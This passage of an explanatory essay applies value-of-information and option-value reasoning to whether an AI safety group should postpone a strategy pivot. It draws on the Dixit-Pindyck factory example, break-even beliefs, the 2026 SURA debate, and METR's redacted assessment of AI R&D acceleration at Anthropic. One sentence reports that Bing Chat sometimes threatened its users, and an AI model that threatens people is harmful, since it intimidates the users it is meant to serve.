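# Value of information as a test for deferring a change of AI safety strategy

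## What waiting for evidence can be worth

In decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, the value of information is the expected gain from making a choice after seeing a piece of evidence instead of before. Firms use it to judge whether a market survey is worth its price, and engineers use it to judge whether to run another test. It also applies to organizations working on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. These organizations often suspect that they should change what they work on, but decide to wait for better evidence first.

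Suppose a group spends most of its money on research that takes a decade to produce results. Some of its staff now think that AI able to replace top human researchers will arrive within about two years, a view known in the field as short timelines. If they are right, most of the research will come too late, and the group should switch to work that could help almost immediately. If such AI is much further off (long timelines), switching would waste years of progress. The leaders find the case for switching fairly strong, but they agree to look at new measurements of AI capabilities, due in a few months, before deciding.

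A strategy pivot is a change in what an organization mainly works on, disruptive enough that the organization cannot make and reverse it at will. In a deferral, the organization stays with its present strategy for now, with the stated aim of deciding later on better evidence. The particular result it says it is waiting for is the awaited evidence. People who defend a deferral often say that it preserves option value, meaning what a decision-maker gains by keeping a choice open instead of making it now. It is easy to use the phrase without calculating that gain. In *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, MichaelA (2023) says that such arguments often get at something important but usually oversimplify.

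### Evidence that costs nothing

Suppose first that the evidence is free in every sense: it costs no money, it takes no time, and the group may ignore it. Then seeing it before choosing can never lower the expected value of the choice. The proof is short. Call the act that looks best today a′. After any result z, the group can still do a′, so the best act it can find at that point is at least as good as a′, judged by what it then believes. Sometimes it is better. The value of the information is the average of these improvements, each weighted by the probability of the result:

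Value of information = sum over results z of P(z) × [value of the best act given z − value of a′ given z]

Every bracket is zero or more, so the sum is too. Planning to look at the evidence does not change how good a′ is on average, because today's belief is the average of the beliefs the group expects to hold after the possible results. The average is therefore a fair comparison with choosing now.

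In the same formula, if a′ remains the best act after every possible result, every bracket is zero and the information is worth nothing. The whole test depends on this result, which holds even when the information would greatly change the group's beliefs. For example, a group that would pivot whether the score was high, low or inconclusive gains nothing for this decision by seeing the score first.

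When evidence can change the act, its value depends partly on how good it is. Perfect information would remove the uncertainty completely, for example by revealing which timeline is the true one. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, called this clairvoyance in a 1966 paper, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). Nobody can obtain clairvoyance, but its value is usually easy to calculate and gives an upper limit for real studies, because a study that only reduces an uncertainty cannot be worth more than knowledge that removes it.

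Howard's own example is a company bidding for a contract. The company does not know its own cost of doing the work, which may lie anywhere from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which may lie anywhere from 0 to 2. With no further information, its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of about 0.28. Learning its own cost before bidding would add only 0.01 to the expected profit. Learning the lowest rival bid would add 0.28, or 27 times as much, although the range of uncertainty is only twice as wide. This is because knowing the rival bid, unlike knowing its own cost, lets the company decide whether to win the contract. So the question a group is most unsure about need not be the one whose answer is worth waiting for.

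Most real evidence, such as a benchmark score or a forecast, is an imperfect signal that shifts the probabilities without settling the matter.

### A factory worth waiting for

Waiting usually means giving something up, and the standard example of how to weigh that loss comes from the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A firm can build a factory for 1,600 that will produce one item a year forever, at no running cost. The item sells for 200 now. Next year the price will rise to 300 or fall to 100, with equal probability, and then stay there. Interest is 10%, so an endless yearly payment starting next year is worth ten times its yearly amount today.

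If the firm builds now, it pays 1,600, earns 200 this year, and from next year earns an average of 200 a year, worth 2,000 today. That comes to −1,600 + 200 + 2,000 = 600. Someone using a conventional calculation would stop there and decide to build.

If the firm waits a year, it builds only if the price has gone up. In today's money, the cost of 1,600 paid next year is 1,455, and the income of 300 a year is worth 3,000. The price has an even chance of going up, so waiting is worth ½ × (3,000 − 1,455) = 773. The option value is the difference between this and the value of building now, which is 173. The lecture notes *TIØ 1* work through both calculations and get the same figures.

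The 173 is the value of perfect information minus the average cost of getting it a year late. If the firm could learn today that next year's price will be high, it would build at once and gain 1,600. If it learned that the price will be low, it would not build, because building would lose 400. Its average gain would be 800, which is 200 more than from building without knowing the price, so perfect information is worth 200 in this example. If the firm instead waits a year to learn the price and the price is high, it misses a sale worth 200 but saves 145 in interest on the building cost, a net loss of about 55. The price is high half the time, so the delay costs 27 on average, which leaves 173.

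Unlike the clairvoyant's, the forecasts of someone who is right three times in four are worth nothing to this firm, because it would build whichever price was forecast. Even after a forecast of a low price, it has one chance in four of gaining 1,600 and three in four of losing 400, an expected gain of 100. A forecast of a low price stops the firm from building only if the forecaster is right more than four times in five. If the forecaster is right nine times in ten, the forecasts are worth 100, half the value of clairvoyance.

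Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, used the same factory at half the scale, where building now is worth 300 and waiting 386. He noted that this result depends on the firm being able to invest later and on the investment being irreversible, meaning that the firm cannot get its money back. If the firm in the larger example could sell the factory next year for the full 1,600, it could build today, collect this year's income, and sell if the price fell. That plan is worth about 827, more than waiting, because a firm that can undo its choice learns just as much by building as by waiting. The argument for waiting therefore applies to pivots, which are hard to undo, but is much weaker for a three-month trial project.

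### How the wait fails

Suppose next year's price will be either 250 or 150 instead of 300 or 100. The average is still 200, so building now is still worth 600. But at 150 a year the factory earns 1,500 in today's money against a cost of 1,455, so the firm would build at either price. Waiting is now worth ½ × (2,500 − 1,455) + ½ × (1,500 − 1,455) = 545, which is 55 less than building now. The price is still uncertain, with one possible price two-thirds higher than the other, but learning it would not change the firm's decision.

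The earlier example, with prices of 300 and 100, changes if the firm could lose the opportunity to build while it waits. Pindyck mentions a patent about to expire, and a market with room for one firm that a competitor is about to enter. If the opportunity survives the year with probability s, waiting is worth 773 × s, which equals the 600 from building now when s is about 0.78. If s is lower, the firm should build today, even though the news would be just as accurate and would change its decision just as often. At even odds of survival, waiting is worth 386, more than a third less than building now.

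These two failures give the two questions of the test for a deferral:

- Will the evidence arrive while a change can still work?
- Would any likely result alter the choice?

If the answer to either question is no, waiting has no value. The timing question is a matter of degree, since evidence that will probably arrive in time may still not be worth waiting for, as the figure of 0.78 shows. That threshold is specific to the factory, and an organization with different stakes will have a different one.

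Waiting can still be wrong when the answer to both questions is yes, because delay has its own downside. Pindyck shows this by lowering the building cost in his version of the factory example. Converted to the larger scale, his result is that the firm should build at once if the cost is below about 1,283. At a cost of 1,250, the firm would still refuse to build if it saw the price fall to 100, so the news would change its choice. Yet building now is worth 950 and waiting only 932. An organization has to make the same comparison with its own payoffs before it can justify waiting.

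The term option value is ambiguous. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates two quantities that economists have given nearly the same name. The first is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to postpone. In the example with a building cost of 1,250, a firm that postponed and then built without looking at the price would expect 864. Looking raises this to 932, so learning adds 68. This value can never be negative, for the reason given in the proof above. The second is the net gain from postponing over the best choice available today, which is zero here because building now beats waiting. As Traeger shows, learning can therefore have a positive value even when acting at once is better. Someone who defends a deferral by saying "we will learn something" is appealing to the first quantity, which is almost always positive. The group needs to know the second, so from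 here on option value means the net gain.

MichaelA argues that delay can beat acting now only if the later decision will be better informed or the action will have become more valuable, for example because outside conditions have improved. The second is a legitimate reason to wait, but it does not depend on awaited evidence, so a group that relies on it should justify it separately.

### Irreversible choices and later learning

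Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, made the case for this kind of caution about irreversible choices in 1974, before the factory example. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would compare the expected benefits of developing a piece of wild land with those of preserving it, and pick the larger. They showed that this comparison undervalues preservation when development is permanent and people may later learn what the land is worth, because preserving the land now lets them decide later whether to develop it.

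A chapter in the OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* illustrates the argument with a forest whose natural value may turn out high or low. If the owner waits and the value proves high, keeping the forest is worth 320 and clearing it 140. If the value proves low, keeping it is worth 60 and clearing it still 140. The better choice depends on what the owner learns, and an owner who has already cleared the forest can't act on that information. Waiting adds this value only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and learning. The chapter states that delay gains nothing without the prospect of learning.

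The gain from waiting is not always large. In a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests, summarized in the OECD chapter, Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuation of the forests right. Corrigan and colleagues found a much bigger effect when they surveyed 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa. To give up a year of learning, people wanted more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. The sample was small, and a survey about a lake is weak evidence about research strategy. Still, the two results suggest that nobody should assume the size of the effect in advance.

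The forest example makes waiting look safer than it often is, because a forest left standing can still be cleared next year. Climate policy is a closer parallel to the AI safety group's position, because both acting and waiting have irreversible effects. The OECD chapter points out that money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, but neither can the chance to prevent warming that has already happened. Similarly, pivoting uses up staff, money and reputation that the group cannot fully recover, but if timelines are short, staying permanently loses months in which the new work could have mattered. Irreversibility alone is therefore not a reason for the group to stay put.

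This reasoning applies to a group that would pivot if it had to make a final decision today, just as the firm would have built the factory if the choice had been now or never. If a group's present evidence already favours its present strategy, it doesn't need to appeal to option value. It should stay because staying looks better, and say so. It can still read new results and change its mind without giving anything up, since it isn't putting off a change it already favours. The problem is that a group that leans towards pivoting and a group that has quietly decided against it may both say they are waiting, and outsiders can't tell them apart.

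## Writing down the choice and the belief that would reverse it

A group that says it is keeping its options open may never have listed them. To apply the test, it has to write down what it would do if it stayed, what it would do if it pivoted, who decides, and which uncertainty separates the two courses. For the group with the decade-long research, the statement might look like this:

- Staying: the group keeps its staff on a multi-year programme of alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend.
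- Pivoting: within three months, the group moves most of its staff and money into a push to slow frontier development, meaning the building of the most capable AI systems.
- Decision-maker: the director, with the board's approval.
- Uncertainty: whether timelines are short or long.

Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes safety progress, the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely, from capability restraint, the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. The group's research serves safety progress, and its campaign would serve capability restraint.

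The description of the choice has to be specific enough that an outsider could tell whether the group had pivoted. If pivoting only meant "paying more attention to policy", hiring one person would count, and nobody could say what the group was putting off.

### The break-even belief

Suppose the director scores how much good the group would do in each case. The research does a lot of good if it has time to finish and little if it doesn't. The campaign does the most good if dangerous systems are close, and some good otherwise.

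| | Short timelines | Long timelines | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 2 | 10 | 6.0 |
| Pivot | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |

The director puts the probability of short timelines at 0.5, which makes pivoting slightly better. If p is that probability, staying is worth 2p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 8p, and pivoting is worth 8p + 5(1 − p), or 5 + 3p. The two are equal when 11p = 5, so the break-even belief is 5/11, or about 0.45. The group should pivot if p is above that and stay if it is below.

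The general formula needs only two quantities. Let G be what the group gains by having pivoted if timelines are short (here 8 − 2 = 6), and L what it loses by having pivoted if they are long (10 − 5 = 5). Then:

Break-even belief = L / (G + L)

The staff don't have to agree on how bad short timelines would be for the world, because the formula uses only differences between scores. Subtracting 20 from both scores in the short-timelines column would not change the break-even belief.

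The director's 0.5 is less than five percentage points above the break-even belief, so a modest piece of evidence or a change of decision-maker could reverse the choice. If the director thought the probability was 0.6 and the head of research thought it was 0.4, they would make different choices from the same table. The statement therefore has to name a person, because an organization has no belief of its own to compare with 0.45.

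Changing strategy usually has one-off drawbacks, such as severance pay, months of confusion, or the loss of a funder. If these take c points off each of the pivot's payoffs, the payoffs fall to 8 − c and 5 − c. The gain G shrinks by c and the loss L grows by c, so their sum stays at 11 and the break-even belief becomes (5 + c)/11. If c is 0.5, the break-even belief rises to 0.5, which removes the director's case for pivoting. If c is 1, it rises to about 0.55, and if c is above 6, the group should stay with its current strategy even if it is certain that timelines are short.

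Since such small costs can decide the matter, the group should estimate c before anyone works out which answer it produces. The estimate should include only costs that the pivot would cause. It should exclude money already spent on the research, which the group can't recover by staying, and any cost the group allowed for when it scored the pivot. In the example, c is zero, which assumes that the 8 and the 5 already allow for the disruption.

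### Rough numbers are enough

The group can learn a good deal from its estimates without pretending they are precise enough to distinguish a campaign worth 8 from one worth 7.

The group can begin by ranking the pivot against staying, first assuming short timelines and then assuming long ones. If one strategy is better in both cases, the group should choose it regardless of its beliefs about timelines, and evidence about timelines is worth nothing for this decision. If the ranking changes, for example because the pivot is better under short timelines and staying is better under long ones, there is a break-even belief to look for.

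The group can find the break-even belief from a single ratio. Each person estimates how many times larger the gain from pivoting would be if timelines are short than the loss from pivoting would be if they are long. If that ratio is r, the person's break-even belief is 1/(1 + r). In the example r is 6/5, which gives 0.45 again. People often find this easier than scoring four outcomes, and it avoids arguments about units.

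If the staff can't agree on a ratio, they can use ranges. Suppose they agree that G is between 4 and 8 and L is between 3 and 6. The break-even belief is lowest, at 3/11 or about 0.27, when the gain is largest and the loss smallest. It is highest, at 6/10, when the gain is smallest and the loss largest. A director who put short timelines at 0.7 should pivot whichever values in those ranges are right, so making the scores more precise would be wasted effort. At 0.5 the decision depends on the values of G and L, so the group has reason to refine its payoff estimates as well as its forecasts.

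Estimates are more informative when several people make them separately. Suppose five members of staff give ratios of 3, 2, 1.2, 1 and 0.5. Their break-even beliefs are 0.25, 0.33, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.67. If the probability of short timelines is 0.5, three of them would pivot, one would be indifferent and one would stay. Before taking the middle figure, the director should ask the person at 0.67 to explain their estimate. That person may have seen a risk the others missed, such as the group losing access to an AI company's models because of the campaign.

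Seth Herd and cousin_it (2026), in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, used a similar method on nearly the same choice as the example's. They exchanged statements in private, then revised them in response to each other until both agreed to stop. They convinced each other on many points, and their positions converged a lot. An organization copying the method should also keep the first drafts, because agreement reached through discussion can hide what people originally disagreed about. Unlike the example's, their question is how to split effort between aligning AI and slowing it down. A group that could realistically do half of each should add that as a third strategy with its own payoffs.

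### Whether the group could go back

People who prefer to stay often say that a research programme is easier to stop than to start. If the group stays, it can still pivot next year, but if it pivots, its researchers will take other jobs and it may never rebuild the team. On this view, a group in doubt should stay, because that choice is easier to undo.

Two posts from November 2026 take opposite sides of a similar argument about the AI industry as a whole. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that short-run progress is driven by investment, which depends on momentum. Because markets are easily spooked, wolajacy thinks a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and interest, and that restarting would be difficult. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) sees little risk that AI development would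 stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people don't forget about something so valuable. She compares the worry to that of someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. She also thinks stopping too much would be far less bad than stopping too little, so for her the decision hardly depends on whether a restart would be hard.

Neither argument transfers directly to a single research group. A small team doesn't depend on stock market sentiment, which is wolajacy's main reason for expecting a restart to fail. But it may depend on four or five people who know how the work is done, and they may not come back even if, as Grace argues, the world remembers a valuable technology. A group can check most of the relevant facts by asking its researchers whether they would stay through a year of different work, asking its funders whether the money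 could move and later move back, and looking at how long it took to fill its last few senior posts.

Even if the claim is true, it doesn't clearly favour staying. A pivot means stopping one thing and starting another, and a campaign needs staff, contacts and a reputation that the group doesn't have yet. If starting is the hard part, staying for another year postpones it. Stopping may also be harder than it sounds when a programme has three-year grants, doctoral students and a public commitment to finish. So "we can always pivot later" is a prediction, and the group should give its reasons for believing it.

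A group can also make a choice easier to undo by planning the reversal in advance. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants AI companies to pause research and development as soon as possible. Writing for the project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) also gives a condition for ending the pause. Governments would first try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, development would resume, as slowly as possible without losing to China. A research group could plan similarly by keeping two senior researchers in post and writing down what would make it return to its earlier strategy. A pivot that the group can easily undo deserves a higher score under long timelines than the 5 in the table, which assumes that the group doesn't go back.

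### When timelines are not the disagreement

The example assumes that people agree on the options and payoffs and are unsure only about timelines. That assumption failed badly in a public argument in the autumn of 2026.

In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) sorted strategies for surviving advanced AI into two broad plans. Plan A is a global pause on AI development, hopefully lasting decades. *Introducing Plan A*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a version from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China jointly control the supply of new AI chips and both know where all the existing ones are. Plan C applies if nobody secures such a pause in time. The leading companies that take the dangers seriously would pause together for as long as their lead over the next competitor lasted, perhaps two months or six. They would spend that time on alignment research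 with the help of AIs on the brink of superintelligence, and release the result just before their rivals caught up.

Plan A benefits from public awareness, informed politicians and technology for verifying a treaty. For Plan C to work, the careful companies must be far ahead, have good alignment teams, and actually use their lead when the time comes. Alexander prefers Plan A but wants to keep Plan C as a backup. He objects to a position he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), which holds that careful companies should stop now, whatever their rivals do, and that concerned employees should quit. He thinks this would make Plan C much less likely to succeed and Plan A little or no more likely.

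One reply was that he had left out an option. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) describes a company that stops its capability research on its own, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if others don't follow. The company would lose less of its lead than if it stopped permanently, and it would keep people it needed to start again. But Irving also thinks it would be hard to get companies to agree to conditional pauses, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about how rivals are responding, which they tend not to do.

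Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that Plan A probably won't happen and that Plan C accounts for a large share of the good outcomes. He mainly disputes the payoffs. He expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even Plan C on balance, though he isn't sure, and he agrees that extreme versions could harm it. He also says that supporting Plan A while preparing for Plan C is right for the world in aggregate but not obviously right for a particular group. An organization filling in the table should therefore score what its own staff could add rather than what the whole field ought to do.

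Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He thinks it amounts in practice to the ordinary race for dominance, in which each side trusts only itself with a dangerous technology. He describes two views of the future, one in which AI is as big as the industrial revolution and another in which it could destroy the world within three years, and finds a natural reason to object to the race in each. Changing how likely he thinks each view is would therefore do little to reconcile him to Plan C.

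Alexander replied that a mutual pause was his first choice and a pause among the careful companies his second, and accepted that the companies might fail to agree on one. He compared SURA to asking good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Ben Pace (2026) quotes this reply and answers with the analogy of a militia that plans to overthrow the government before the drug cartels can, and then restore democracy. They disagree about whether the more careful competitor is a lesser evil that deserves support or another offender, and no forecast of when powerful AI will arrive would help settle that.

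Timelines matter to some participants. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Nicholas Decker (2026) sides with Alexander partly because he sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years. He argues that a pause now would waste the careful companies' lead. Evidence that the danger was closer might change his mind about that. But he also argues that a pause would be permanent because nobody will ever know for certain that alignment is solved, and this objection would apply however close the danger was.

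This kind of disagreement leaves the table with no break-even belief. Suppose the group's campaign would press individual companies to stop, and two possible directors both put the probability of short timelines at 0.5. The first thinks the campaign would mostly weaken the careful companies, and scores the pivot 1 under short timelines and 4 under long ones. Staying scores 2 and 10, so it is better in both cases. The second thinks the campaign would help whichever plan the world ends up with, and scores the pivot 8 and 11, so pivoting is better in both cases. The break-even formula gives 1.2 for the first director and −0.2 for the second, neither of which is a possible probability. Even if both directors believed a new forecast that raised the chance of short timelines to 0.9, neither would change course.

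Evidence about other questions could still change their minds. They could look for signs that rivals would follow a company that paused, or that governments act when employees resign in protest. According to Alexander, evidence of this kind has already changed the field's strategy once. Until about 2023, most people in AI safety thought a global pause was unlikely and prepared for Plan C. After ChatGPT, they put more work into Plan A because the public's reaction made a pause look more achievable.

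## Naming the evidence and checking that it will be produced and seen

A group that has written down its choice can usually say that it is waiting for evidence about timelines. That is too vague for the test, because some evidence about timelines appears every week. The leaders in the example could keep their promise to look at new measurements by reading almost anything, and nobody would notice if they broke it. A usable description of the awaited evidence names the result, its producer, its expected date and the way the group will read it:

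- Result: an estimate of how much faster AI is now improving at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, than it did in the past.
- Producer: METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, using data that Anthropic shares with it.
- Expected date: May 2027.
- Reading: the director treats an estimate clearly above METR's last one as evidence for short timelines, and one clearly below it as evidence for long timelines. If the difference is within the margin of error, the director's belief stays where it is.

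The date is a guess based on METR's record. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, shows that METR published its review of the relevant part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on 8 May, and its review of the same part of the August report on 5 November. Each review came out about three months after the report. If Anthropic publishes another report in February 2027, METR's review should come out around May. Two cases are little evidence for a forecast, but the group will be able to tell when its guess has failed.

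Describing evidence precisely is harder than it looks. A post from early 2025, *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, lists signs that would support a fast path to AI able to replace people in most economic work. One is that a new OpenAI model "consistently wows people", which two readers could dispute indefinitely. Another is the release, preferably before the end of 2025, of a model that is larger than its contemporaries and an impressive advance on many fronts. Readers could still disagree about "impressive", but the second sign has a date, and anyone can check whether a larger model came out.

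### Three kinds of evidence

Scaling results show how much more capable models become as developers use more computing power, more data and better training methods. Every new model adds a data point, but a single point rarely settles what the trend is. In November 2026, people still disagreed about whether progress at Anthropic had sped up or had merely jumped once. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the company's public models alone could support the case for a single jump, at the model called Mythos, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. The difference matters to the example group because a single jump brings dangerous systems closer by a fixed amount, while a faster rate keeps bringing them closer.

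Different measures of the trend can also conflict. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an acceleration on three metrics around the time that companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On a fourth metric, based on the WeirdML V2 test, a single straight line fitted the data best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. A group waiting for the trend to become clear should therefore choose a measure and say how many more models it needs to see.

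Evaluation outcomes, the results of tests on particular models, depend on the evaluator having access to the model and on the test being hard enough to tell one model from another. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes about half the time. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model could already do most of the tasks in the test. If a group had decided that a time horizon over 24 hours would count as evidence for short timelines, this result would not have shown whether the model had passed that threshold.

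Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (20 November 2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure, based on METR's evaluations of public models. Other tests have the same problem. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organization RAND, that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. A group planning to wait a year for a test result should ask whether the test will still be informative by then.

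Policy signals are government decisions and publications, such as a vote on a bill or an official evaluation of a model. Many follow a calendar, which makes them easier to plan around than research. But legislatures postpone votes, and governments can withhold findings. *AI #172*, an issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, reports that in June 2026 the US government told its AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to stop publishing evaluations. An organization waiting for the center's next evaluation would have lost that evidence, even if the center kept testing.

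### METR's assessment of Anthropic

According to the early 2025 post, how much AI is accelerating AI research was probably the most important question about timelines, and people outside the leading companies would probably not be able to see the answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave outsiders a partial answer on 5 November 2026.

METR spent eleven weeks inside the company with a team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR did not test the unreleased models, and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that it neither requested nor received access to them.

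The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 this score had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After also considering other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

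The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in the models' scores. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

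Because these numbers differ, a group should name in advance the figure, the baseline and the document it will use. If it had promised to treat "an acceleration above 1.5" as evidence for short timelines, staff who wanted to pivot could now cite 1.9 and staff who wanted to stay could cite 1.4. The comparison period is also easy to confuse. METR compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The news agency AP (2026) described the pace as about twice that of a year ago, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared it with the previous twelve months.

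### What an outside organization could learn

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this, and it published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

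An organization that had waited for the assessment would have learned METR's estimate of the rate, its view that AI was now the main cause, and its confidence that training compute was not. But it would not have learned why METR gave AI so much of the credit. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted version, points out that Anthropic redacted those reasons.

The missing analysis of bottlenecks is a bigger problem for the example group. Its choice depends on whether timelines are short, so it needs to know whether the acceleration will continue. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But outsiders cannot check how METR looked for one, and they don't know how far progress on well-specified tasks carries over to open-ended research.

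The group therefore had to rely largely on METR's account of data that METR had seen. There are good reasons to take that account seriously. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions and took no payment from Anthropic. It disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from the company and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. But METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies, and its team was not unanimous about the main conclusion. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. Even if he is right, the group still has to decide how much weight to give METR's account. It can decide this before the next assessment, and if METR's account wouldn't be enough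 to change its mind, it shouldn't wait for a document that Anthropic may redact.

Without METR, outsiders would have had less information. The risk report that Anthropic published in August described a significant speedup of its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. A group that had named the August report as the evidence it was waiting for would have read "not yet" without knowing how close the estimate was to 2.

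The news was also old by the time outsiders could check it. The August report's cut-off date was 15 July, according to Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared almost four months later. In it, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

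### How awaited evidence fails to come

Sometimes nobody is producing the evidence. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. An organization waiting for that figure now has no source for it and no date when it will arrive. A lack of money was probably not the reason, since METR had announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

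*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the available evidence on AI depends on who does the research, who pays for it and what is easy to measure. AI companies employ or fund many of the researchers, and a benchmark score is much easier to produce than a study of effects on society. Unprecedented disasters leave no data until they happen. The paper's example is the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings before the tenth. A lack of evidence that timelines are short may mean only that nobody with access has looked, or that those who looked did not publish.

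Casper and colleagues respond to people who want a high standard of evidence before governments make regulatory commitments that are hard to reverse. They argue that this standard is self-defeating when it blocks transparency rules, because those rules would produce the evidence. They also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research in order to delay regulation. An AI safety group has no such industry to protect, and a pivot is a serious commitment, so it is reasonable for the group to want good evidence first. But its standard is also self-defeating if it waits for evidence that nobody is producing. In that case, the group can commission a study or press companies to disclose more, and if it does neither, it has no reason to expect to know more next year.

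In other cases the evidence exists but its owner withholds it. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Casper and colleagues note that the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Sarma and colleagues expect AI companies to be reluctant to share measurements of how far AI has automated their research, because of competition and possible trouble with regulators. Those measurements are among the most useful for judging timelines, and the more they reveal about how to build better AI, the more reason a company has to hide them.

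Evidence can also arrive on time but be too ambiguous to use. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, and cited a survey of how its staff used them. In May, METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but partly because of evidence that appeared later, including its own evaluations. In October, Anthropic staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and the company as a whole could still be moving only twice as fast.

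Finally, experts may still disagree after the evidence appears. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that people's views about automated AI research rest on different assumptions about how that research works, so new data may not resolve their disagreements. Cotra's reading of METR's estimate illustrates this. She reasons that if the pace of progress has doubled without faster growth in training compute, the methods for building AI must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. She gives the two equal weight, so labour must have increased by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, she suggests about ten times.

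Most of that result comes from the equal weights. If methods are improving 2.5 times as fast, Cotra's model requires about six times as much labour. Someone who gave labour four-fifths of the weight would need only about three times as much, and METR's published number can't show which weighting is right. Similarly, when Thomas Kwa modelled what a figure published by Anthropic implied about its researchers' productivity, he noted that others at METR disagreed with his conclusion. After the November assessment, some forecasters, including Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026), sharply shortened their timelines, but Mowshowitz (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026) still found many sceptics. A group that plans to wait "until the experts agree" has therefore not named a result it can expect to see.

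### Surprises that nobody can name

The group might object that it isn't waiting for any particular result, because important news is often unexpected and an organization that has kept its options open can respond to it. This objection has some merit. By Alexander's account, the public's reaction to ChatGPT changed the field's strategy, and few people would have listed that reaction in advance as evidence to wait for. Sarma and colleagues also recommend that planners stay able to respond to unanticipated developments.

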